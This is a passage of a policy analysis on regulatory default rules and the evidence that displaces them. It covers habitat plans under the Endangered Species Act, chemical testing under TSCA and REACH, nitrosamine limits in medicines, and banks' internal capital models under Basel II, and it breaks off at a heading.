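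Enforcement became a real threat in the 1990s, under Bruce Babbitt, President Clinton's Secretary of the Interior. The California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, lives in coastal scrub that new suburbs were rapidly replacing. Listing it as a protected species threatened to halt development across much of San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Landowners, developers, local officials and conservationists drew up regional plans that set aside thousands of acres as reserves and restricted building around them. The plans for Orange and San Diego counties technically came under a special rule for the gnatcatcher that worked much like the permit. By September 2001, landowners and officials across the country had negotiated more than 360 habitat plans, covering 30 million acres.

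Babbitt also gave landowners more flexibility, so an easier exit may have contributed to the increase along with a more credible threat. The number of plans measures how often landowners used the exit, not how the animals fared. But unlike a company that prints a warning label, a landowner can't get this permit without producing information. Applicants must supply species counts, vegetation descriptions and details of each species' needs, much of which the government could hardly have collected itself.

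### Bargaining under threat

Some landowners in southern California complained that the supposedly voluntary negotiations looked like extortion. Karkkainen, who favours the approach, concedes that the line between a principled penalty default and extortion "is a fine one".

The complaint has more force against habitat plans than against California's exposure levels. A factory that stays below a published level is exempt whether or not officials approve of it. With a habitat plan, the same department lists the species, enforces the prohibition and decides whether to grant the permit. The Secretary can also demand measures beyond those in the statute, so a landowner who offers to set aside half his land cannot know whether the department will ask for more.

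## Chemicals without data in the United States and Europe

Proposition 65 and the Endangered Species Act burden a business until it produces evidence. For forty years, American law did roughly the opposite for most industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company could generally sell an untested chemical, and EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order tests. The European Union's 2006 regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals (REACH) keeps a chemical off the market until its manufacturer or importer has filed safety data.

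### A circle in the American law

Congress declared in TSCA that manufacturers should be responsible for developing adequate safety data. Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that little of that aim survived in practice. About 62,000 chemicals that were already in commerce when the law took effect stayed on the market. To order tests on one of them, EPA usually had to show that the existing data were insufficient and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Wagner calls this a "vicious circle of ignorance", because the best evidence of such a risk would often have come from the tests that had not been done.

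EPA could require tests without first finding signs of harm if companies made a chemical in large volumes and many people were exposed to it. For new chemicals, the agency could also treat the molecule's structure as evidence. It drew up 45 families of suspect structures, and a company whose new chemical belonged to one of them often had to run extensive tests.

Other new chemicals faced much less scrutiny. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it began production and send whatever safety data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. If the agency did not act within those 90 days, production could start. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 per cent of these notices included health or safety test data.

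EPA's procedures made it hard to obtain data on existing chemicals, because each testing requirement needed a formal rule. Officials told auditors in 1994 that they had rarely used this power, largely because making a rule was slow and expensive. The agency mostly negotiated voluntary testing agreements instead. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals.

### How many chemicals lacked data

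Cranor's *Information Generation and Use* (2008) gives estimates that a National Research Council committee made in 1984. Wagner cites three later counts of chemicals produced in the highest volumes, by the Environmental Defense Fund (a campaign group), the Chemical Manufacturers Association, and EPA.

| Year | Who counted | Chemicals | Share lacking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | National Research Council | 12,860 made in volumes above a million pounds a year | 78% had no toxicity information |
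| 1984 | National Research Council | 13,911 made in smaller volumes | 76% had no toxicity information |
| 1997 | Environmental Defense Fund | Highest-volume chemicals | 71% lacked an agreed minimum set of data |
| 1997 | Chemical Manufacturers Association | 100 of the highest-volume chemicals | 33% had insufficient data |
| 1998 | EPA | Highest-volume chemicals | About half lacked basic safety information |

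These figures do not show a trend, because the 1984 committee counted chemicals with no information at all, while the later studies counted those with less than a minimum amount of data. The Environmental Defense Fund searched only the major databases, so it would have missed studies that companies kept private. That may explain part of the gap between its figure and the industry's, but even by the industry's count, a third of the sample lacked adequate data.

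The two figures from 1984 are nearly the same, although revenue from a high-volume chemical can pay for a study much more easily than revenue from a low-volume one. If a restriction had depended on the data, the companies with the most to sell would have had the most reason to test. Under TSCA, a good result did not bring extra sales, whatever the chemical's sales volume.

### Why a permissive default rewards ignorance

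A permissive default leaves a product unrestricted while data are missing, the reverse of a conservative default. Legal scholars began to examine its effects on research well before Europe abandoned it. Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argued that the law affects how much toxicity data people produce, and that it could produce more and better data if it took the economics of research into account. She recommended tying the public cost of research on hazardous chemicals to the businesses that made the research necessary.

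Wagner put the charge more strongly. A company that tests its chemical pays for the study, and competitors who sell the same chemical can use the result. If the study finds harm, the company may have to report it to EPA and can expect tighter regulation and lawsuits, while a finding of no harm only lets it keep selling the chemical as before. This is the case in the earlier model of a firm's decision where the gain is zero and the firm would refuse even a free test. Wagner treats the resulting ignorance as a burden that companies pass on to the public, much like pollution.

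EPA put a chemical called DMP on a list of hazardous substances whose releases companies must report. A federal court removed it in 1997 because the only two studies available were Soviet studies from the 1960s with too little documentation. The companies that released DMP avoided having to report their releases because they had not studied it any better.

Data may be missing because the natural systems involved are complex and tests are expensive, rather than because companies preferred to remain ignorant. Wagner accepts that complexity matters but points out that companies spend heavily on research in medicine and technology, which are also complex, because they can profit from it. A comparison within American law supports her. Makers of new pesticides must run a prescribed set of tests before selling them, and in 1984 about 38 per cent of pesticides had no toxicity information, half the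 share for industrial chemicals. Many of the untested pesticides had been on sale before the stricter rules began.

Wagner also lists exceptions, including the industry's research on how chloroform causes cancer. The companies involved had a costly default to displace, unlike the makers of most TSCA chemicals.

### What changed in 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016, and EPA can now require tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It can do so by order, instead of writing a rule, when it needs the information to review a new chemical, decide which existing chemicals deserve priority, or complete a risk evaluation. EPA still has to pick the chemical and explain why it needs the test, and an existing chemical that it has not picked can stay on sale with no data.

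The change for new chemicals was greater. EPA must now reach a decision on each notice, so a company can no longer begin production just because the agency hasn't responded. If EPA finds the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds that the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, or that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, it must issue an order that protects against that risk. An order might limit production, require protective equipment, or forbid the company to exceed a certain volume until it submits a particular study.

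Such an order is a conservative default that evidence can displace. But the amendment did not require a minimum set of tests for every notice, so a company can still submit one with almost no data. EPA then compares the molecule with similar known ones and uses models to estimate exposure. A chemical that resembles a harmless one may pass review without testing, but a company with an unfamiliar molecule may have to either accept a restriction or do a study.

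### No data, no market

Before REACH, Europe had much the same problem as the United States. From 1981, companies had to test a new chemical before selling it, but around 100,000 older ones could remain on sale untested. Public authorities were supposed to assess the risks of the older chemicals but put only 141 on a priority list. The testing rule also gave companies a reason to keep using older chemicals, which needed no tests.

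REACH put old and new chemicals under one system and moved the work of assessing them to industry. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must send a file to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) or join an existing registration, as Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation* explains. Each higher band of annual volume adds to the data the company must supply.

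| Tonnes a year | Main tests added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Irritation and skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, a single swallowed dose, short-term harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day study in animals, a screening test for harm to reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study, a study of development before birth, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| Over 1,000 | A study of development in a second species, a fuller study of reproduction, sometimes a cancer study |

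Volume is an imperfect guide to danger, since people may be more exposed to 5 tonnes of an ingredient in a household spray than to 5,000 tonnes of a substance that never leaves a sealed plant. Europe's scheme was designed partly around what a company could afford. It also kept, on a smaller scale, the American problem of needing evidence of possible harm before tests could be required. In the lowest volume band, a company registering an older substance could leave out the toxicity tests unless there were already signs that the substance might be hazardous.

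A company also does not have to run every test in the table. It can argue that test results for a similar substance apply to its own, which is called read-across, or that the weight of other evidence makes a test unnecessary. Before running the longer animal studies, it must send ECHA a proposal and wait for permission. This requirement is meant to prevent needless use of animals.

### Sharing the studies and the bill

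REACH addresses Wagner's point about competitors who benefit from a study without paying. Companies that register the same substance normally submit one joint file. A newcomer may not repeat a study on vertebrate animals that someone else has done. It has to ask for access, and the owner has to provide it in return for a fair share of the cost. If they cannot agree, ECHA can let the newcomer use the study, and the owner can claim payment. Once a study has been in ECHA's files for twelve years, others can use it for free in registering.

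Sharing the cost of a required study can decide whether a small seller stays in the market. Suppose the study costs €120,000 and a company expects to earn €50,000 from the chemical in Europe. The company would withdraw if it were the only supplier and had to pay the full cost, but if six companies split the cost equally, it would pay €20,000 and stay.

Boardman's objection to penalties that fall equally on all competitors is weaker here, because companies cannot pass the cost of a sales ban on to their customers.

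### Safety margins inside REACH

For substances above 10 tonnes a year, the company must also assess the risk. If the substance is hazardous, this normally includes calculating a derived no-effect level, the exposure that people should not exceed. The company calculates it by applying assessment factors, REACH's equivalent of EPA's uncertainty factors, to the results of animal studies. ECHA's guidance supplies default factors for a company that has no better information.

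For oral doses in rats, the default factors are 4 for the difference in body size, 2.5 for other differences between species, and 10 for differences among members of the public. Multiplied together, they give 100, the same as the older tenfold factors. The guidance then adds a factor for the length of the study, because a month-long study may miss harm that takes years to appear. In the table, the animals tolerated 60 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in every study.

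| Length of the rat study | Factor for length | Total factor | Limit for the public (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 6 | 600 | 0.10 |
| 90 days | 2 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Most of a lifetime | 1 | 100 | 0.60 |

A company with only a 28-day study can therefore triple its limit by doing a 90-day study, as long as the harmless dose does not fall. If the longer study shows that the rats tolerate only 20 milligrams, the limit stays at 0.10, and if they tolerate less, the limit falls. The limit rises unless the longer study shows that the chemical is at least three times as potent as it seemed.

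Above 100 tonnes a year, REACH generally requires the 90-day study anyway, so the smaller factor gives a company no additional reason to do it. Between 10 and 100 tonnes, REACH requires only a 28-day study, and a company might do the 90-day study to get the smaller factor. As with boron, that depends on whether people's exposure is close to the limit.

A company can also replace the defaults by arguing for different ones. ECETOC, the industry-funded centre that proposed a lower factor for boron, published its own general factors, which, like ECHA's, do not depend on data about the particular chemical. It would use 3 instead of ECHA's 5 for differences among workers and drop the 2.5 for remaining differences between species. For workers exposed to a chemical with a 90-day rat study, ECHA's defaults multiply to 100 and ECETOC's to 24.

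For boron, EPA decided whether to lower the factor. Under REACH, the registrant decides, records its reasons and starts using the new limit, and ECHA may never review the decision. Linda Schenk and colleagues in Sweden studied the limits that registrants had set for chemicals that workers inhale, and found that registrants often departed from the default factors. Some of these departures may rest on good evidence, but if nobody enforces the standard for displacing a default, a company can narrow its safety margin without doing any research.

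### What the files contain

By the last deadline for older substances, in May 2018, companies had sent ECHA nearly 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances. No earlier programme in Europe or the United States had approached this total. The total does not measure how many new experiments companies ran, because many registrations relied on old studies or on data from similar substances (read-across). Some of the gain came from companies disclosing results they already held, which is also useful but easier to achieve than new testing.

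ECHA issues a registration number after checking only that the file is complete, and examines the science later in a sample of cases. The law originally required it to check at least 5 per cent of the files in each volume band, and the Commission raised this minimum to 20 per cent in 2020. By the end of 2023, ECHA had examined about a fifth of full registrations. Many of these checks led ECHA to demand more data, but it tends to choose files that look weak, so the failure rate among checked files overstates the rate among all registrations.

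Two German federal agencies avoided that bias when they screened the files for more than 1,800 substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. They reported in 2015 that over half failed at least one of the requirements they examined. Many others were too complicated to judge quickly because the company had offered an argument in place of a test. These substances had the largest sales, and their makers could best afford the work.

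The filings are poor because companies have every reason to file under REACH but much less reason to exceed the minimum. Filing gives a company access to the entire European market, whatever its test results show. A thorough study costs more and could lead to a hazard label or a restriction, while a weak argument for skipping the study costs little and may go unexamined for years. By contrast, a company that wants to reduce a safety margin needs convincing evidence, provided that someone checks it.

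### What the comparison proves

The figures of 21,500 European substances and fewer than 200 American testing requirements measure different things, so comparing them does not show that conservative defaults produce data. American companies also supplied data without being ordered to. In 1998 EPA launched a programme in which companies volunteered to provide basic data on high-volume chemicals. Wagner notes that companies agreed partly because EPA had greater legal power over those chemicals.

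Europe before and after REACH is a better comparison, because the companies and most of the chemicals were the same. Before REACH, authorities had to assess chemicals themselves and struggled with 141 substances. Once companies stood to lose their market under REACH, they filed data on thousands. Together with the record on American pesticides, this is strong evidence that companies supply data when they are required to and would otherwise be excluded from the market.

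REACH uses both a duty to supply data and a margin that data can reduce, but its files are much weaker evidence for the margin because nearly all of them come from the duty. Under a duty, officials specify the tests in advance and get the results even when the company expects bad news. They cannot easily require an unusual study, such as one of boron clearance in pregnant women, because they would have to know beforehand that it was worth doing. Under a reducible margin, the company decides which studies to do, and it will do only those it expects to have favourable results.

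### A revision that stopped

The European Commission announced in 2020 that it would revise REACH. According to European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*, the ideas under discussion included stronger compliance checks and a mixture assessment factor, an extra margin to allow for people's exposure to several chemicals at once. The Commission's internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a draft on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision for now. *EU REACH regulation* (Ranger, 2026) quotes her as saying that reopening the law "would not be helpful" when industry needs certainty. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision.

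The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes through committees of national officials. These changes could be substantial because the annexes contain the data requirements. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* explains that this route does not require the Commission to consult the Parliament or the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) says that registration of polymers, which REACH largely exempts, appears to be no longer under consideration, but that the Commission could still ask for more data on substances in the low-volume bands, where REACH now requires the least.

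In August, The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported that no major changes were expected soon. A group of chemists had proposed their own factor for mixtures, because exposures that are each within their limits can be excessive together. Britain, which has run a separate version of REACH since leaving the EU, is moving more slowly still. Ranger reports that the British government plans to postpone the first deadline for submitting data from October 2026 to October 2029.

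## Nitrosamines in medicines: a default limit and the tests that raise it

Regulators publish default limits for nitrosamines, a family of impurities in medicines, and list the evidence that can raise them. In Europe they also state the new limit that will apply if a test succeeds, whereas nobody could have said in advance how far good data would reduce the safety margin for boron.

### From valsartan to other medicines

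In mid-2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that the blood pressure medicine valsartan contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals. Honma (2025), in *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, traces the contaminated ingredient to a Chinese supplier. Companies recalled valsartan around the world, and later the heartburn medicine ranitidine and the diabetes medicine metformin.

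Nitrosamines form when nitrites react with amines, a class of nitrogen compounds that includes many drugs. Tablet fillers can contain traces of nitrite, so the reaction can happen during ordinary manufacturing. Scientists have tested more than 300 nitrosamines on rodents. FDA's *Nitrosamines as Impurities in Drugs* (2021), a public workshop report, puts the share that caused cancer above 90 per cent. A figure in *Tissue-specific mutagenicity of N-nitroso-methylphenylamine assayed by the transgenic rodent assay* (Xia, Yan and colleagues, 2026) implies 82 per cent.

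The best-studied nitrosamines are small molecules such as NDMA, which turn up in many products. Others form from the drug itself and are usually unique to it. *The in vitro alkaline comet assay with liver models* (Djuari, Londenberg et al., 2026) reports that most of these have no cancer data of their own, although many of the parent drugs have been on sale for decades. The main international guideline on impurities that damage DNA dates from 2014 and, as Honma notes, generally leaves out medicines already on sale, so their makers had little reason to look for such impurities.

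### How regulators arrived at 18 nanograms

Under that guideline, a patient may take in up to 1,500 nanograms a day of an impurity that damages DNA but has no cancer data. For nearly all chemicals, a lifetime at that dose would cause less than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. Nitrosamines are among the few groups too potent for this rule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) instead used a default of 18 nanograms a day. FDA attributes that figure to a reassessment of the animal data by Lhasa and Leadscope, two developers of toxicology software.

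The underlying calculation starts from the daily dose that causes tumours in half the animals in a study. Like EPA's default for chloroform, it assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so reducing the risk from one in two to one in 100,000 means dividing the dose by 50,000. For NDMA, the starting dose is 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 50,000 and multiplying by a body weight of 50 kilograms gives a limit of 96 nanograms a day.

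By the same calculation, a limit of 18 nanograms suits a compound about five times as potent as NDMA. A few nitrosamines are more potent than that. *Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines*, a list published by Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), includes a compound with a limit of 8 nanograms. The default is therefore cautious but not the worst case, and a cancer study could in principle lower a company's limit.

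For a medicine with a maximum dose of 300 milligrams a day, a daily limit of 18 nanograms is 0.06 parts per million, and a limit of 1,500 nanograms is 5 parts per million. The higher limit is much easier for manufacturers to meet. It can also save them money on routine checks, because companies in Europe are allowed to stop testing every batch if the impurity stays consistently below a tenth of its limit and they understand where it comes from.

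### What each kind of evidence earns

The European rules are in EMA's *Questions and answers for marketing authorisation holders/applicants on the CHMP Opinion* (2025), and the American rules are on FDA's web page *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits*. The limits in the table are in nanograms per day.

| Evidence | EMA | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical structure only | 18, 100, 400 or 1,500, depending on the category | 26.5, 100, 400 or 1,500, depending on the category |
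| Cancer studies of a similar compound | Limit based on that compound's potency | Limit based on that compound's potency |
| Negative enhanced bacterial test | 1,500 | 1,500 if a mutation test in mammalian cells is also negative and metabolism data support it |
| Negative mutation study in live rodents | The much higher limits for ordinary impurities | May support more than 1,500, but not necessarily the limits for ordinary impurities |
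| Adequate cancer studies of the compound itself | Limit based on its own potency | Limit based on its own potency |

Regulators introduced the structural categories in the summer of 2023. Most nitrosamines do no harm until liver enzymes attach oxygen to a carbon atom next to the nitrogen. The molecule then breaks down into a fragment that binds to DNA. An assessor can score a compound from a drawing of the molecule. The score depends on the number of hydrogen atoms on the carbons next to the nitrogen, which affects how easily the reaction happens, and on other features that speed it up or slow it down. The score puts the compound in one of five categories, with the most potent in category 1. Categories 4 and 5 both have a limit of 1,500 nanograms.

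The bacterial test is a version of the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count the mutants. They add liver extract to supply enzymes that bacteria lack. The standard test can miss nitrosamines such as NMPA, which causes cancer of the oesophagus in rats. NMPA has little or no effect on bacteria with rat liver extract but causes mutations with hamster extract. The enhanced test uses both extracts at high concentration and includes two nitrosamines known to cause mutations, to check that the method works. EMA has accepted only this version for tests begun after August 2023.

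A negative result raises the limit from the default of 18 nanograms to 1,500, about 83 times as high. If the result is positive, EMA tells the company to base the limit on the compound's structural category or on a similar compound that has been tested, which the company could have done without the test. A compound in category 4 keeps its limit of 1,500 nanograms even if it causes mutations in bacteria. A company that runs the test therefore risks little beyond the cost and the duty to report the result, whereas a chemical company with a bad result under REACH might face a hazard label.

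The odds of passing are harder to judge. Djuari and colleagues describe the enhanced test as very sensitive but poor at clearing harmless compounds. A safe impurity may therefore fail, and the company then has to pay for an animal study or accept the structural limit. In the United States, even a company whose impurity passes needs two more kinds of data to reach the 1,500 limit.

EMA requires companies to reduce nitrosamines as much as possible, even below the limit, whatever the evidence shows. The general guideline allows a higher limit for other impurities when treatment is short, but EMA does not normally allow this for nitrosamines, so a nitrosamine in a ten-day antibiotic has the same limit as one in a medicine taken for life.

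### Nebivolol: structure first, then data

Nebivolol, another blood pressure medicine, can form its own nitrosamine. If nothing were known about the molecule, the European default would allow 18 nanograms a day. In August 2023 Australia's regulator, the TGA, which uses the same structural categories, put the compound in category 4 and set the limit at 1,500 nanograms a day. In July 2025 the TGA reclassified it as non-mutagenic and moved it to the limits for ordinary impurities, which depend on the dose of the medicine. Under the European guidance, an impurity qualifies as non-mutagenic if a well-conducted mutation study in animals is negative.

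| Basis of the limit for nebivolol's nitrosamine | Limit (nanograms a day) | Parts per million in an assumed dose of 10 milligrams |
|---|---|---|
| Class default | 18 | 1.8 |
| Structural category, 2023 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Non-mutagenic, 2025 | Ordinary impurity limits | Depends on those limits |

The structural rule accounts for the entire 83-fold increase, and no company had to test anything. Only the last step required new evidence about the compound. FDA still lists nebivolol's nitrosamine in category 4 with a limit of 1,500, so the reclassification has not yet raised the limit in the United States.

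A bacterial test may have raised one regulator's limit for the nitrosamine in dorzolamide, a glaucoma medicine. The FDA puts this nitrosamine in category 2, with a limit of 100 nanograms. The TGA allows 1,500 nanograms and gives no structural category, as one would expect after a negative enhanced Ames test, although its list does not state the reason.

### How many limits rest on data

FDA lists about 290 limits. Two of them, for NDMA and a close relative, are based on cancer studies of the compound itself, and seven are based on studies of a similar compound. The other 280 or so are based only on the compound's structure.

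Australia's November 2025 list has about 230 entries, and about 50 of them have no structural category. The limits for those entries are based on data about the compound or a tested relative, and the list does not separate the two. The TGA treats 13 of these entries as non-mutagenic. Australian officials have therefore replaced structural limits with more specific ones much more often than American officials have, as their differing standards would suggest. American limits can still be higher than Australian ones. For one nitrosamine that forms from the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, FDA uses a tested relative and allows 1,300 nanograms, while Australia uses the structural category and allows 400.

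The published revisions show limits rising for two reasons. In October 2024, FDA raised the limit for a nitrosamine in sitagliptin, a diabetes medicine, from 37 to 100 nanograms. The old limit was based on a related compound that had been tested and the new one on the nitrosamine's structural category, so the increase did not depend on a new study of the compound. In Australia, only the entries for nebivolol and bupropion, an antidepressant, carry an update later than October 2024. The TGA's *Established acceptable intake for nitrosamines in medicines* still gave both a limit of 1,500 nanograms that month, and both are now classed as non-mutagenic. No revision that gives both the old and new figures lowered a limit, but most revisions omit the old figure, so some limits may have fallen.

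Regulators sometimes keep the structural limit even when cancer data are available for a compound. Two databases give different potencies for NMPA, the oesophageal carcinogen, and the usual calculation converts these to limits of about 140 and 340 nanograms. The FDA and the TGA both use the structural limit of 100 nanograms instead. The cancer studies are old, and regulators may not consider them adequate.

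About half of FDA's structural limits are already 1,500 nanograms. Companies gain nothing from running the bacterial test on those compounds, because passing it would give the same limit. Passing would still raise the limit substantially for the roughly one in six compounds in category 1, which include the nitrosamines of common antidepressants and antihistamines. The categories spared companies a great deal of testing, so regulators learned less about compounds with reassuring structures.

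### What research followed

Experts at FDA's 2021 workshop identified large gaps in what was known about how much NDMA the human body makes, how quickly people repair the damage it causes, and how nitrosamines from complex drugs behave. Much of the research since then has been collaborative.

HESI, a non-profit organisation that brings together regulators, companies and universities, runs the largest programme. Its members include FDA, EMA, Pfizer, Novartis and Teva. HESI's *Nitrosamines Research Program* describes a trial, funded by an FDA grant, in which 16 laboratories ran Ames tests on 32 nitrosamines. Drug companies also contributed anonymous data on 33 nitrosamines so that researchers could compare results from cells and animals, and the group measured mutations in animals for seven compounds. Other members are checking which structural features predict potency, and their results could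 change the categories.

HESI also reviewed studies of eight nitrosamines and found that tumour rates followed the total lifetime dose more closely than the daily dose or the length of exposure. If regulators accept this, they could allow more of an impurity in all medicines that people take briefly, including those whose makers had tested nothing.

Government scientists have done some of the work that companies might avoid. At an FDA laboratory, Xia and colleagues gave rats NMPA in their drinking water for 28 days. Mutations in a marker gene rose to between 4.3 and 5.6 times the normal level in the oesophagus and less than twofold in the liver, with no significant increase in bone marrow. A study of bone marrow alone could have made a known carcinogen appear harmless. A regulator that raises limits in response to negative animal studies therefore has to specify which tissues to examine.

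It is hard to say how much of this research the default limits caused. The recalls would have prompted some of it anyway. Regulators also ordered companies to look for nitrosamines, and EMA gave them until March 2021 to evaluate the risk for every medicine with a chemically made ingredient. That requirement explains why companies measured how much of each impurity their products contained, but not why anyone tested whether the impurity was harmful, since that was optional.

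The limits better explain the optional tests. If companies had no way to raise the limits, one that found a nitrosamine would have had reason only to remove it. The 13 non-mutagenic entries in Australia are the clearest sign that someone produced evidence and a regulator rewarded it, although the list does not identify who paid for that evidence. Rival makers of the same drug can also use a published limit, which may be why a consortium did so much of the work.

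### Recalls, shortages and interim limits

A company can also meet a strict limit without studying the impurity, by changing the recipe, the packaging or an ingredient's supplier. But a new recipe takes time, and a medicine that exceeds its limit cannot stay on sale unless the regulator makes an exception.

FDA makes exceptions when recalls would probably disrupt supply. By February 2026 it had published nine interim limits, including these:

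| Medicine | Normal limit for its nitrosamine (nanograms a day) | Interim limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protriptyline | 26.5 | 3,000 | 113 |
| Fluoxetine | 100 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Nortriptyline | 26.5 | 600 | 23 |
| Amitriptyline | 26.5 | 450 | 17 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1,500 | 12,000 | 8 |

The first four are antidepressants. These increases reflect the risk of a shortage rather than evidence of safety from companies. Fluoxetine's nitrosamine has caused mutations in bacterial tests. Australia lists ciprofloxacin's nitrosamine as non-mutagenic, so the American exception for that drug may add little risk for patients.

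FDA asked companies to finish testing for nitrosamines formed from the drug itself, and to submit any changes to their products, by 1 August 2025. In June 2025 it conceded that many could not do so and accepted progress reports instead. In July it extended eight interim limits by a year. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that companies in Europe can use higher interim limits while they make corrections that take up to three years from the date the regulator first published a limit. Such exceptions keep medicines available, but they postpone the penalty that would give a company a reason to test or reformulate.

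These costs may have brought little protection in some cases. People also take in nitrosamines from bacon, beer and grilled meat, and their bodies probably make some too. One scientist at FDA's workshop used DNA damage in blood samples to estimate that average background exposure was equivalent to 144 micrograms of NDMA a day, 1,500 times the limit for a medicine. The workshop's experts warned that the methods behind the estimate might be flawed, and some argued that a contaminated medicine adds to a patient's risk whatever the background exposure. Honma, of Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, accepts that strict limits improve the quality of medicines but wants the next revision of the international guideline to weigh them against the benefits of treatment.

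The regulators' lists record limits but not withdrawals, so they cannot be used to count the products that companies dropped without testing. The companies most likely to drop a product this way sell old, cheap medicines with several competitors, and may not earn enough from them to pay for an animal study.

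## Bank capital: when firms' own models replace the standard formula

A bank that wins approval for its own risk model calculates its new capital requirement itself, unlike a drug company that passes the enhanced bacterial test, which gets a new limit that regulators chose in advance. The bank keeps recalculating its requirement for as long as it uses the model.

Banks mostly lend money they owe to depositors and other creditors, whom they must repay even when borrowers default. Regulators therefore make banks fund part of their lending with money from shareholders. This money, called capital, absorbs losses first. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on a formula for the minimum. A bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight, and its capital must equal at least 8 per cent of the total, known as its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary company loan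 had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of €100 required €8 of capital whether the company was sound or struggling.

### Replacing the formula

The committee's second agreement, Basel II, kept a standard formula but let a bank use its own model instead if supervisors approved it. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within a year, and an official equation turns this estimate into a risk weight. Bankers call a failure to pay a "default", but this meaning is unrelated to default rules.

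Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, describe how Germany applied these rules from 2007. To replace the standard formula with its own model, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. It had to check the model against actual losses every year. It also had to move nearly all its lending to the new system, typically within five years, and could not choose which individual loans to move. This limited its ability to use models only where they gave low figures.

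Only 45 of 1,603 German banks applied to use their own models, and they were the ones that could best afford to build them. The gain from a lower capital requirement grows with a bank's lending, while much of the cost of building models is fixed.

The standard formula is a default that evidence can displace, but it is less cautious than an uncertainty factor. Toxicologists divide by 100 to err towards safety, whereas a weight of 100 per cent was a rough figure for company loans in general, and some loans need more capital than that. The evidence is also less stable, because a bank can change whom it lends to after supervisors approve its model, while the kidneys clear boron at the same rate after EPA accepts a study of it. Many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and their staff can use judgement about matters such as the quality of a borrower's management.

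### The same German firms under two rules

Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the 45 banks used their own models for some loans and the standard formula for others. The banks estimated the risk of both groups of loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans under the banks' own models. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups using 2008–2012 data from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

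For loans where the banks' own estimates set capital requirements, the banks put the average chance of failure at 1.8 per cent, and 2.6 per cent of the loans failed. For loans where the estimates had no effect on capital, the banks put it at 2.6 per cent, and 2.2 per cent failed.

The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so the researchers looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with a different capital rule applying at each bank. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it determined the bank's capital requirement. The gap remained after they allowed for differences between banks.

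A bank that knows a borrower well may be right to give a lower estimate. But if better knowledge explained the gap, the approved models should have predicted failures more accurately, and they underestimated failures in every year of the study. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records, and could do so for only a small share of the loans. The approved models were slightly better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so the banks had learned something about which borrowers were riskier, even though they understated the overall risk.

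The understatement was largest where it reduced required capital the most. The official equation is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in the estimates for them lowers the requirement sharply. The table divides the loans into four equal groups.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of failure | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, from the bank's estimates | Capital per €100, from actual failures |
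|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The standard formula would require €8 in every row. Actual failures justified lowering this for the safest group, but to €6.10, not €1.90. The banks' own estimates raised the requirement well above €8 for the riskiest group, so the rule could increase requirements as well as reduce them. Using actual failure rates would have increased the capital required across all four groups by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The period includes a recession, when more firms fail than usual, but the gap continued through the recovery.

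Banks may have understated risk unintentionally. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so each bank will tend to make the loans whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues could not rule this out. It fits their finding that the understatement came mainly from new loans and that banks did not lower their risk estimates for old ones when the rule changed. It fits less well with the higher interest rates banks charged. Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same firm, as one would expect if they were trying to reduce the capital they had to hold.

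Supervisors had trouble seeing this because they examined one model at a time and did not know the interest rates. For the safest group, the banks predicted that about 0.06 per cent of loans would fail in a year, and 0.53 per cent did. At that rate, a portfolio of 200 such loans would have about one failure a year. If failures are independent, it would have none in about one year out of three, so a supervisor could wait a long time for convincing evidence that the model was wrong.

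### Different banks, same loan

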